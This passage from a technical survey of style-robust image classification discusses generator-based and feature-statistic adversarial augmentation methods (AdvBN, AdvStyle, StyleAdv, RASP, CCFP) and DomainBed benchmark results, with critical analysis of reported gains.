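| Ordinary training | 90.2 / 18.6 | 96.5 / 40.4 | 83.5 / 3.3 | 78.1 / 0.2 |
| Pixel-based adversarial training, limit of 4 | 91.1 / 60.9 | 95.3 / 48.9 | 81.4 / 52.9 | 76.6 / 9.7 |
| Random mixing | 90.4 / 23.5 | 96.7 / 39.4 | 84.5 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 0.4 |
| Adversarial mixing | 92.3 / 74.6 | 97.6 / 84.3 | 85.7 / 69.6 | 79.5 / 48.0 |

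Adversarial mixing reduced the smile detector's error on unaltered photographs by about a fifth, from 9.8% to 7.7%. Random mixing used the same generator but reduced the error by only 0.1 points, so the generator alone does not explain the gain. Gowal and colleagues suspect that the style of CelebA's test photographs differs slightly from that of its training photographs, but they did not measure the difference. They also did not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. On attribute 3, a simple augmentation that pastes part of one image into another did as well as adversarial mixing on unaltered photographs.

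The altered faces suggest that the ordinary smile detector had learned to associate brighter skin and rosier cheeks with smiling. Gowal and colleagues think these pictures resemble flash photographs, in which people smile more often.

### What adversarial mixing assumes

The method assumes that the label never depends on the fine style. This is plausible for smiling, but it would be false for hair colour or make-up. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other attributes, so readers cannot check the assumption for those attributes.

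Styles that change the correct label do more damage in a worst-case search than in random sampling. If 1% of random styles do this, random mixing mislabels 1% of pictures. A search with five random starts has a 4.9% chance of including at least one mislabelled picture, and it is likely to select that picture because a good classifier has a high loss on a wrong label.

The generator must also cover the styles that the classifier will later be used on. In the experiment with red digits, the generator's training data included at least a few green and blue ones. Without them, the search might not have found these colours. The accuracy figures under the stronger search do not show whether the generator covers enough styles, because training and testing used the same generator.

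Finally, encoding must preserve everything that matters for the label. The encoder only approximates each photograph, so details that the generator draws poorly can disappear or change. Gowal and colleagues reduced all pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which hides small errors but would not be acceptable for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading X-rays.

Gowal and colleagues tested adversarial mixing only on digits and faces, with a small network. The CelebA test had no deliberate distribution shift, and the digits had random colours instead of reversed ones. The researchers did not compare adversarial mixing with the conditional variance penalty or IRM, which they point out require additional annotations.

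### A test on face recognition

In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested generated styles on larger networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They searched for an edit that lowers the network's similarity score between a face and another photograph of the same person. The search changes the whole latent code of a newer StyleGAN, so it can alter apparent age and pose as well as lighting. Because no part of the code stays fixed, only a limit on the total size of the edit guards against changing the person's identity.

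Training uses a fast version of the search that takes three steps, while testing uses 30. On a standard collection of faces, one network's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 84.3% under edits of size 2, and from 39.5% to 50.7% under edits of size 3. On a second collection, it rose from 59.6% to 65.4% under edits of size 2, and from 34.6% to 35.3% under edits of size 3. Accuracy on unaltered faces did not fall. The test used only 372 pairs of photographs in total.

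Shapira and colleagues also tested their networks against an attack that edits images with a different kind of generator, which addresses part of the coverage problem. Under one strong setting of this attack, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 54.2% on the first collection and from 22.6% to 27.7% on the second. However, the attack also makes invisible changes to the pixels, and the training included a defence against pixel changes. In a separate comparison, that defence raised accuracy against the attack by up to 9.3 points, so part of the improvement may have little to do with style.

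People who checked the edited faces were much less able to recognise the same person at size 3. Shapira and colleagues describe tests at this size as stress tests, not realistic conditions. But they also set the limit to 3 in training, where the search takes such large steps that most edits reach it, so some training pictures probably no longer looked like the person named in their label.

Preparation took about nine GPU-days, most of it spent encoding the faces and adjusting the generator to reproduce them. Each training run used eight GPUs for about four days.

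### Learning the allowed changes from pairs

Instead of deciding which layers of a generator control style, a trainer can learn the allowed changes from grouped images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs such as two photographs of the same scene in different light. They train a generator $g$ that takes an image $x$ and a code $z$ and produces a changed version of $x$. The learned perturbation set contains all versions whose code is short enough:

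$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder takes both images of a pair as input and stores in $z$ the information needed to turn one into the other. Unlike the conditional variance penalty, a learned perturbation set can also apply the changes learned from pairs to unpaired images.

Wong and Kolter prove that, for a well-trained model, the set contains a close approximation of the real changed image, so a worst-case search does not miss the changes in the data. They also prove that real changes have a reasonably high probability under such a model, so random sampling produces them often enough. The set may still contain some images with altered content, and a worst-case search may find them.

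They first learned a set from CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 severe corruptions, such as fog, blur and pixelation. The table gives accuracy in percent. "New corruptions" are three kinds absent from training, and the last column gives accuracy under a worst-case search at the largest code size they tested.

| Training method | Unaltered | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
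| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| Training on the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set worked better than training on the corrupted images used to build it, probably because the set can produce many blends and intermediate degrees of corruption. Wong and Kolter overstate the worst-case advantage in their text. They compare 66% for their method at a medium code size with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but their table gives 37.2% for training on corrupted images at that size.

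The results for lighting were less favourable. Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify the material at each point in an image, using about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Under varied lighting, training directly on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for training on worst cases from the learned set and 37.2% for training with one fixed lighting angle. Training on the learned set did better only under the worst-case search, with 35.4% compared with 27.1%. That search uses the learned set itself, which favours the method trained on it. If photographs of every scene in many kinds of light are already available, training directly on them may work better.

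### Models of natural variation

Paired images are hard to collect for some changes, such as snow on a street sign. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore train what they call a model of natural variation on two unpaired sets of images, for example signs in clear weather and signs in snow, without needing labels. The model encodes a clear image into content and style, replaces the style code, and decodes an image that should look as if it came from the snowy set.

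Without paired images, training mainly pushes the generated images, as a whole, to resemble the snowy set. If that set contains more stop signs, turning some other signs into stop signs would improve the match. The same problem arises in the counterexample by Mahajan and colleagues described earlier, so the two sets should contain a similar mix of objects.

Robey and colleagues tested whether such a model also protects against changes more severe than those it was trained on. For each corruption, they trained a model on traffic signs with none of it and signs with a moderate amount, then tested the classifiers on signs with the highest amount. The ordinary classifier had labels for both the uncorrupted and moderately corrupted training images, while theirs had labels only for the uncorrupted ones.

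| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | With model of natural variation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 74.8 |

The models also worked on types of objects they had not learned from. Robey and colleagues learned models of five corruptions from ten ImageNet classes and applied them to 50 other classes. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightness and from 20.9% to 31.1% for snow. They also report large gains over AugMix, a method that combines standard image alterations, but AugMix's accuracy on three of the corruptions was 0.6% to 1.1%. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in that comparison.

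In another test, they applied two models one after the other to prepare a classifier for two changes at once. On photographs of house numbers with changes in both brightness and contrast, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%.

### When a worst-case search helps

Robey and colleagues compared three ways of choosing styles from the same model: sampling at random, keeping the worst of several random draws, and following the gradient. The table gives percentage accuracy after the change named in each row.

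| Images and change | Ordinary training | Random | Worst of several draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brightness | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| House numbers, contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| German traffic signs, brightness | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| German traffic signs, contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| Other traffic signs, snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
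| Other traffic signs, haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| Other traffic signs, rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

Keeping the worst draw made little difference, probably because the published procedure compares the total loss of whole batches, not single images. Easy and hard styles largely cancel out within a batch, so the worst batch is only slightly harder than a typical one. The gradient search was much better than random sampling in one row and much worse in three. The search may concentrate on a few extreme styles and leave the classifier with too few examples of ordinary ones.

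A worst-case search helps most when the generator rarely produces the harmful styles, as with the red digits. It matters more for a simple classifier, which can't fit every style equally well and so fits the common ones better. It also helps when the user cares about worst-case accuracy. In Wong and Kolter's experiment on corruptions, the search raised worst-case accuracy by 12 points over random sampling but changed accuracy on typical corruptions by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Random sampling takes less computation and is usually sufficient when the generator often produces the harmful styles and the goal is average accuracy.

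### Style variants from diffusion models

Recent work often replaces StyleGAN with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. A common way to edit a photograph is to add some noise to it and then remove the noise with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". Adding more noise gives more variety but preserves less of the original.

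Image generators let a trainer describe styles in words. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes a set of 4,096 images in 512 styles. A language model that can also interpret images suggested the styles.

The prompts contain no class names, so that no style becomes associated with a class. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) instead break associations that already exist. They find a description of the object that determines the label, then generate pictures that combine this object with elements from images of other classes. For example, a waterbird could appear in front of a forest.

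Other methods use the classifier to choose the styles. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) tunes prompts to raise the classifier's loss. Many images that fool the classifier have little to do with the conditions in which it will be used, so a second signal steers the prompts towards a target set of images. This requires some knowledge of those conditions. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) instead keeps a record of earlier styles and pushes each new one away from them, while a separate prompt for each class preserves the content. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses the classifier's weaknesses to guide changes to the images, unlike diffusion-based augmentation that does not take them into account.

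The gains are hard to compare across studies because datasets, generators and training procedures differ. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, therefore tested seven methods under matched conditions. Most of their tasks measure whether generated pictures help when labelled data are scarce, not whether they protect against a change of style. The hair-colour experiment described earlier provides more direct evidence of such protection, since training with edited portraits greatly improved worst-case accuracy, though it somewhat lowered average accuracy.

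Generating training images takes considerable compute even without a worst-case search. Li and colleagues generate five pictures for each real one, usually with 25 denoising steps each. For an ImageNet subset of 25,000 photographs, that means 125,000 pictures and about three million steps. Keeping the real photographs as well makes the training set six times as large. A search takes far more compute. The diffusion-based attack that Shapira and colleagues tested took 79 seconds per face, compared with 8 seconds for their own attack. At 79 seconds each, one pass over their 52,269 training pairs would take a single GPU about 48 days. Perturbing feature statistics avoids this computation because it needs no generator.

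Most methods give the new picture the label of the original. How often that label is wrong depends on the class, the prompt and the amount of noise. In several of Li and colleagues' experiments, the editing applied nine tenths of the noising steps, so the result depended heavily on whether the generator had learned the class named in the prompt. Li and colleagues note that generators often fail on specialised classes, such as a particular species of bird or type of blood cell, unless the trainer first adapts the generator with real examples. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) proposes guiding the generator with altered copies of real photographs as well as the class label, to keep the pictures realistic.

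Automatic filters can remove some errors, but a filter may have the same weakness as the classifier. A filter that recognises cows partly by grass may reject a correct picture of a cow on a beach and accept a badly drawn cow in a meadow. People can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the pictures. That sample should come from the pictures the search selects, since errors are likely to be more common there than among random edits.

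## Training experiments with worst-case feature statistics

A trainer can change an image's style without generating a new image by changing the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the classifier's feature maps. These statistics control much of the style, and replacing one image's statistics with another's transfers the other image's visual style. A layer with 256 channels has only 512 such numbers per image, and searching for their worst values requires no network besides the classifier.

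### Random styles

Researchers first changed styles at random. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used style transfer to give a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified the result as 63.9% Indian elephant, 26.4% indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% black swan. Such networks mostly classified these mixed images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. The paper also introduced Stylized ImageNet, in which each photograph takes on the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in this dataset, so the same architecture learned to use shape instead.

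Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the diagnosis of texture bias. They argue that testing a network on images with conflicting cues forces a choice between the cues and does not measure how much the network relies on each. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, they found convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This weakens the claim that ordinary networks ignore shape, but training on stylised images still discourages a network from using texture.

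Stylized ImageNet requires a second, restyled copy of the dataset. MixStyle changes the style inside the network during training instead. It takes two images, usually from different environments, and gives the first one blended statistics:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \mu_a + (1-\lambda)\mu_b, \qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \sigma_a + (1-\lambda)\sigma_b$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a channel has a mean of 2 in one image and 6 in the other, the blended mean always lies between 2 and 6. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-based Style Randomization for Domain Generalization*, criticise this lack of variety and use a small network that combines the original statistics with random noise. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes one method that swaps the statistics of images in the same batch and another, DSU, that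 fits a normal distribution to a batch's statistics and draws new ones from it. None of these methods checks whether the new style is difficult for the classifier.

### Adversarial Batch Normalization

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, search for statistics that raise the classifier's loss. Their method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), changes the values $f$ of a channel to

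$$\tilde f = \delta_\sigma (f - \mu) + \delta_\mu\, \mu, \qquad |\delta_\sigma - 1| \le \epsilon, \quad |\delta_\mu - 1| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean over the whole batch. The multiplier $\delta_\mu$ changes the mean, and $\delta_\sigma$ changes the spread around it. Each channel has its own two multipliers, which all images in the batch share. The search therefore finds a style that is bad for the batch as a whole, not the worst style for each image.

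Wu and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and place AdvBN after its second stage of layers. They leave the layers before that point unchanged and train the later ones for another 20 passes over the data. Each training step works as follows:

1. The early layers compute the features of a batch of 256 images.
2. Six gradient steps change the multipliers to raise the loss. Each step moves every multiplier up or down by 0.2, and the bound $\epsilon = 1.1$ keeps it between −0.1 and 2.1.
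3. The later layers classify both the original and the changed features.
4. The weights of the later layers change to lower the sum of the two losses.

With $g_\theta$ for the later layers, this amounts to

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \ell\big(g_\theta(\tilde f),\, y\big) + \ell\big(g_\theta(f),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The later layers include batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the batch and stores running averages of both for use after training. Mixing clean and changed features would distort these averages, so Wu and colleagues use separate normalisation layers for the two.

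Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. The multipliers $\delta_\sigma$ and $\delta_\mu$ both start at 1, and at every step the loss rises when $\delta_\sigma$ falls and $\delta_\mu$ rises.

| Steps | $\delta_\sigma$ | $\delta_\mu$ | New mean | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 | 6.8, 7.6, 8.4, 9.2 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 10.8, 10.6, 10.4, 10.2 |

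After three steps, the values are higher and closer together, but their order is the same. After six steps, the pattern has nearly vanished and the order is reversed. The bound is therefore wide enough to erase a channel's arrangement of values, which is supposed to hold the content.

Training for 20 passes over 1.3 million images took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, or eight GPU-days. The diffusion-based face attack described earlier would need about six times as long for a single pass over a much smaller dataset.

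### What AdvBN improved

Wu and colleagues tested the network on four altered versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels. Its score, the mean corruption error, weights errors by difficulty, and lower is better. The other columns give percentage accuracy on photographs with Instagram filters, on sketches and on Stylized ImageNet. AutoAugment and AugMix both combine standard image alterations.

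| Training method | Corruption error | Instagram filters | Sketches | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 67.2 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Pixel-based adversarial training | 73.7 | 68.2 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
| Training with Stylized ImageNet | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.9 | 10.4 |
| AdvBN alone | 72.7 | 69.5 | 27.9 | 11.9 |
| AutoAugment | 72.1 | 70.1 | 26.7 | 8.2 |
| AutoAugment with AdvBN | 68.6 | 71.1 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
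| AugMix | 68.4 | 70.4 | 28.5 | 11.2 |
| AugMix with AdvBN | 64.6 | 71.1 | 28.7 | 13.6 |

AdvBN improved every score, including accuracy on unaltered photographs, which rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. The AdvBN network had 20 more passes over the data than the ordinary network, which could explain part of the gain. The AutoAugment rows control for this, because both networks had the same amount of extra training. AdvBN still improved all four scores there, but the gains were smaller than without AutoAugment, except on stylised images.

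Even with AdvBN, the network misclassified 72% of the sketches and 88% of the stylised images. The network trained with Stylized ImageNet had an accuracy of 10.4%, which is surprisingly low given that it had seen stylised images in training, so the comparison may understate the older method's performance.

The figures for sketches and stylised images also depend on which of the two sets of normalisation layers is used at test time, when AdvBN is switched off. Wu and colleagues use the clean set when an ordinary network's accuracy on the new images is close to its accuracy on ImageNet, and the other set when it is much lower. Measuring that accuracy requires labels for the new images, which a user may not have. With the clean set throughout, accuracy is 26.4% on sketches and 9.0% on stylised images, so the gain on stylised images shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.6.

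An average over corruptions can also hide higher error on some of them. Adding AdvBN to AugMix reduced error from 94% to 84% under the most severe Gaussian noise, but raised it from 71% to 80% under the most severe motion blur. AugMix alone would therefore be the better choice for a model that will be used with a moving camera.

Wu and colleagues used the clean set of normalisation layers throughout a test on computer-generated street scenes, so the results do not depend on the choice of layers. The task is to label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The usual score is the mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For a network trained only on a city in spring, the mean IoU rose from 49.7 to 55.4 on the same kind of city at night, and from 16.9 to 25.9 on a highway at night.

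### Later methods and how they protect content

A wide search may change what the picture shows, so later methods try to limit such changes. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdvStyle for street scenes. *StyleAdv* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) addressed few-shot learning, in which a network must recognise new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (Kim and Han, 2023) proposed RASP, and *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed CCFP. RASP and CCFP both target kinds of pictures absent from the training data.

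| Method | Statistics it changes | Direction of the change | Protection of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBN | Batch statistics at one layer | Raises the loss | Limit on the multipliers |
| AdvStyle | Colour statistics of the input image | Raises the loss | Changes only colour and contrast |
| StyleAdv | Each image's statistics after three blocks | Raises the loss | Penalty on changed predictions |
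| RASP | Each image's statistics before three blocks | Towards a random wrong class | Early stopping and mixing with clean features |
| CCFP | Each image's statistics at five places | Away from the original style | Penalty on changed predictions |

AdvStyle makes the smallest intervention, changing only six numbers per image, the mean and standard deviation of the red, green and blue values, in a single gradient step. Every edge stays in place, so each pixel's label remains correct. The labels would not stay correct in a task that depends on colour, such as reading a traffic light. Zhong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 segmentation network on video game scenes and tested it on three datasets of real street images. AdvStyle raised the mean IoU from 27.4 to 37.4, while a search over individual pixels, with the same standard augmentations, reached 34.0.

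StyleAdv changes the feature statistics after the first block of layers, passes the changed features on, and then attacks the next block. It picks its step size at random from 0.8, 0.08 and 0.008. Training also penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and changed features. After training on ordinary photographs, the network had to tell apart five new classes in each of eight other datasets. With five examples per class, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 63.8%. On chest X-rays, where guessing gives 20%, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 26.1%, so a wider range of styles did not make up for features that do not suit the task.

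RASP pushes the statistics towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Kim and Han argue that this gives more realistic styles than simply lowering the score of the correct class. The search stops after five steps, or earlier if the probability of the correct class falls below 0.8. RASP also uses normalised features, which have their mean and standard deviation removed and should hold the content. It blends them with the normalised features of the unchanged image, then applies the new statistics to the blend.

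On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, RASP raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 38.3% to 42.6%. The gain was largest on sketches, from 38.8% to 48.5%, while accuracy on real photographs fell from 57.9% to 56.8%. The protective steps contributed modestly on the smaller PACS dataset, where average accuracy was 84.7% with the full method, 84.1% when the search simply lowered the score of the correct class, and 83.7% without the blending.

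Stopping the search early mattered more on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four kinds of pictures. Accuracy in the later environment was 67.3% with the threshold of 0.8 and 65.7% when the search always took all five steps. Taking all five steps also lowered accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, from 83.5% to 82.4%. Kim and Han found that the two accuracies were correlated for several settings, so a trainer may be able to choose the strength of the search without images from the later environment, an advantage that many methods described earlier lack.

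CCFP learns changes to the feature statistics that make the Gram matrices of the features as different as possible from the originals, rather than searching for changes that produce a high loss. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together and is a common measure of texture. A second copy of the network processes the unchanged image, and a penalty keeps the two predictions close. The method reached 86.6% on PACS with the penalty and 86.0% without it, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training.

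Recent papers apply the same search to other tasks. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses it on a model that outlines objects in a picture, changing the statistics of each object separately within fixed limits. The paper avoids pixel changes on the grounds that they produce fine noise, which models can easily filter out and which does not resemble realistic shifts. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) applies the search to microscope images of cells, whose appearance varies between laboratory runs. According to the paper, a search guided only by the classification loss can make the learned representation collapse if nothing controls the size of the changes.

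### Whether the search beats random changes

Zhong et al. and Fu et al. each compared their search with random alternatives in the same network. The table gives mean IoU on real streets and percentage accuracy in the few-shot test with five examples per class.

| Change to the statistics | Street scenes | Few-shot test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 58.8 |
| Random | 33.1 | 59.8 |
| MixStyle | 34.6 | 60.6 |
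| AdvStyle | 37.4 | 60.0 |
| StyleAdv | Not tested | 63.8 |

Searching for the worst-case statistics gave the best result in both tests, but on street scenes random changes alone gave more than half of the improvement. In the few-shot test, random changes gave only a fifth of it, but AdvStyle, which also searches for the worst case, did no better than MixStyle. The improvement may therefore depend as much on where the search is applied and what else the training includes as on the search itself.

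In Li and colleagues' comparison on PACS, CCFP was 1.7 points ahead of MixStyle and 2.5 points ahead of DSU. When they added CCFP's second network and its penalty on changed predictions to both competitors, the gaps shrank to 1.4 and 1.1 points. More than half of CCFP's advantage over DSU came from parts that work equally well with random changes.

All three comparisons come from the developers of the winning method. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), who developed neither CCFP nor MixStyle, tested both in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*. They trained a small object detector on photographs and tested it on clip art, watercolours and a second set of photographs. CCFP and MixStyle both reached an average detection score of 8.0 out of 100, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training. The methods that changed the features most were not the most accurate.

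### Whether feature statistics contain only style

All these methods rely on the assumption that a channel's mean and standard deviation describe style and not content. This assumption can fail. Suppose a channel is 1 wherever the image is striped and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph where a zebra fills 30% of the picture, the channel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46. In a photograph of a horse, both are 0. Giving the zebra photograph the horse's statistics sets the channel to 0 everywhere, which removes the stripes from the representation.

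This effect is visible in the images that Wu and colleagues decoded from features changed by AdvBN, one of which shows a zebra without its stripes. Fu and colleagues found that StyleAdv tends to disturb the regions that matter most for recognising an animal, such as a cat's fur or a dog's face and feet. They present this as evidence that the styles are hard, but it also suggests that the search changes content.

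Wu and colleagues also decoded the whole ImageNet validation set with and without the change. The network trained with AdvBN recognised 46.8% of the images decoded without the change and 4.7% of those decoded with it. An ordinary network recognised 1.6% of the changed images. Either the training did little to help the network resist such strong changes, or many of the pictures no longer showed their objects clearly. Wu and colleagues also searched for these pictures using a different network from the one in training, which may have made them harder to recognise.

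The assumption becomes less plausible deeper in the network. A ResNet averages each channel of its last feature map over all positions and classifies the image from these averages alone, so they contain all the information the classifier uses, including the content. The experiments are consistent with this. With AutoAugment, AdvBN reached 30.3% on sketches when applied after the second stage, 33.2% after the third and 26.1% after the fourth. Wu and colleagues suggest that changing more abstract features can make them chaotic, though fewer layers also remain to be trained after a late stage. With RASP, changing only the last block raised accuracy on PACS to 80.5%, compared with 83.0% for changing either of the two earlier blocks.

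Changing feature statistics in an early layer can still affect content in later layers. The next layer combines several channels, so strengthening one channel relative to the others changes which patterns that layer detects and where. To limit this effect, RASP uses a blending step to restore the normalised features after each block.

Channel statistics may mean something different in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In StyleAdv, Fu and colleagues arrange these lists in the original grid and treat each position in the list as a channel. With one example per class, StyleAdv reached an average accuracy of 58.6% on the eight datasets, compared with 55.5% for an earlier method that used the same pretrained transformer. This gain shows that changing the statistics is useful in training, but not that the changes affect only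 style. A value in an early convolutional layer depends on a small area of the image, but each patch's representation in a transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer, so the average over patches may already describe the object.

Whether texture and colour count as style depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images rely more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. If a stain's colour identifies a diseased cell, or a field's texture identifies the crop, a search over feature statistics can remove the evidence for the label. Li and colleagues similarly note that normalisation may dilute information the task needs.

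Benelmostafa and Baroud's second test may be an example. They trained the detector on photographs of power-line insulators in clear weather and tested it in snow, rain and fog. The average score was 47.1 with ordinary training, but between 42.3 and 45.9 with MixStyle, DSU, CCFP and two similar methods, all of which had helped on the first test. AdvBN improved the street-scene results in fog, so bad weather alone does not explain the failure. The five methods also lowered the score in clear weather, from 71.2 to between 62.9 and 68.8, even though the conditions matched those in training. But on the first test's source photographs, no method lowered the score by more than 1.4 points. The statistics of the insulator photographs may have carried information that the detector needed. The evidence comes from only one small detector, and the reported scores do not show how much results vary between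 training runs.

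## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training and large pretrained models

Researchers measured most of the gains described so far by comparing their own method with a baseline they also trained, so a method may look good only because its baseline was weak. A benchmark comparison tests many methods under the same conditions.

Domain generalisation benchmarks use data from several environments, usually called domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Researchers hold out one environment, train each method on the others and measure accuracy on the held-out one. They repeat this for each environment and average the results. Every method gets the same network and the same number of attempts to find good settings.

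### Choosing settings without the test environment

A trainer normally chooses a method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty, on held-out images similar to the test images. In domain generalisation the trainer has no such images, because the test environment must stay unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three rules for choosing:

- **Training validation.** The trainer holds out a fifth of the images from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that later images will resemble the training images.
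- **Leaving out an environment.** The trainer leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest and picks the settings that work best on average in the environments left out.
- **Test validation.** The trainer picks the settings that work best on some images from the test environment. Nobody can do this in practice, but it indicates how well a method could do with better settings.

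Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how later data will relate to the training data, and that assumption can matter as much as the method.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared testing program, and used it to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods. Four of these (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) push the features towards the same distribution in every environment. The other four are IRM, Mixup, group DRO and MLDG. Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments, group DRO gives more weight to environments with a high loss, and MLDG simulates a change of environment during training.

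The seven datasets were coloured digits, rotated digits, PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS (photographs from four collections) and Terra Incognita (wildlife pictures from automatic cameras). The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives percentage accuracy for ordinary training and four of the specialised methods.

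| Method | All datasets, training validation | All datasets, environment left out | All datasets, test validation | Coloured digits, training validation | Coloured digits, test validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
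| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They do not claim that the other methods can never do better.

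A weak baseline can easily account for a gain of a few points. Ordinary training reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed but only 83.6% in the CCFP study described earlier, where CCFP's advantage was three points. The two studies may have differed in other ways.

The coloured digits show how the selection rule can decide the outcome. As in the original IRM experiment, colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments, and shape agrees for 75% in each. When the 10% environment is the test, a colour classifier scores 85% on the validation images and a shape classifier scores 75%. Training validation selects settings that favour colour, and test accuracy is about 10%. When either of the other environments is the test, colour agrees with the label in only about half of the training images, so training validation selects settings that favour shape, and test accuracy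 is about 75%. The average across the three tests is 53%, close to the 51.5% to 52.0% that all nine methods reached.

Leaving out an environment works even worse on the coloured digits, where it lowered the accuracy of ordinary training to 34.2%. With only two training environments, each candidate trains on just one, and a single environment contains no evidence that colour is unreliable.

With test validation, IRM scored nearly 12 points higher than ordinary training on the coloured digits. IRM can therefore reduce reliance on colour, but finding the right settings requires images with the colours reversed. On the other six datasets, also with test validation, IRM averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

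### Objections to the comparison

DomainBed does not test methods that use groups. Its datasets seldom show the same object in two environments, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed the groups from the one dataset that usually has them, the rotated digits. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, but they gave each angle different digits because repeating a digit in the test environment would leak test data. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it rules out the true pairs that helped most in the experiments by Mahajan and colleagues. The DomainBed averages are therefore evidence against methods that use only environment labels, but not against the conditional variance penalty, which DomainBed does not test.

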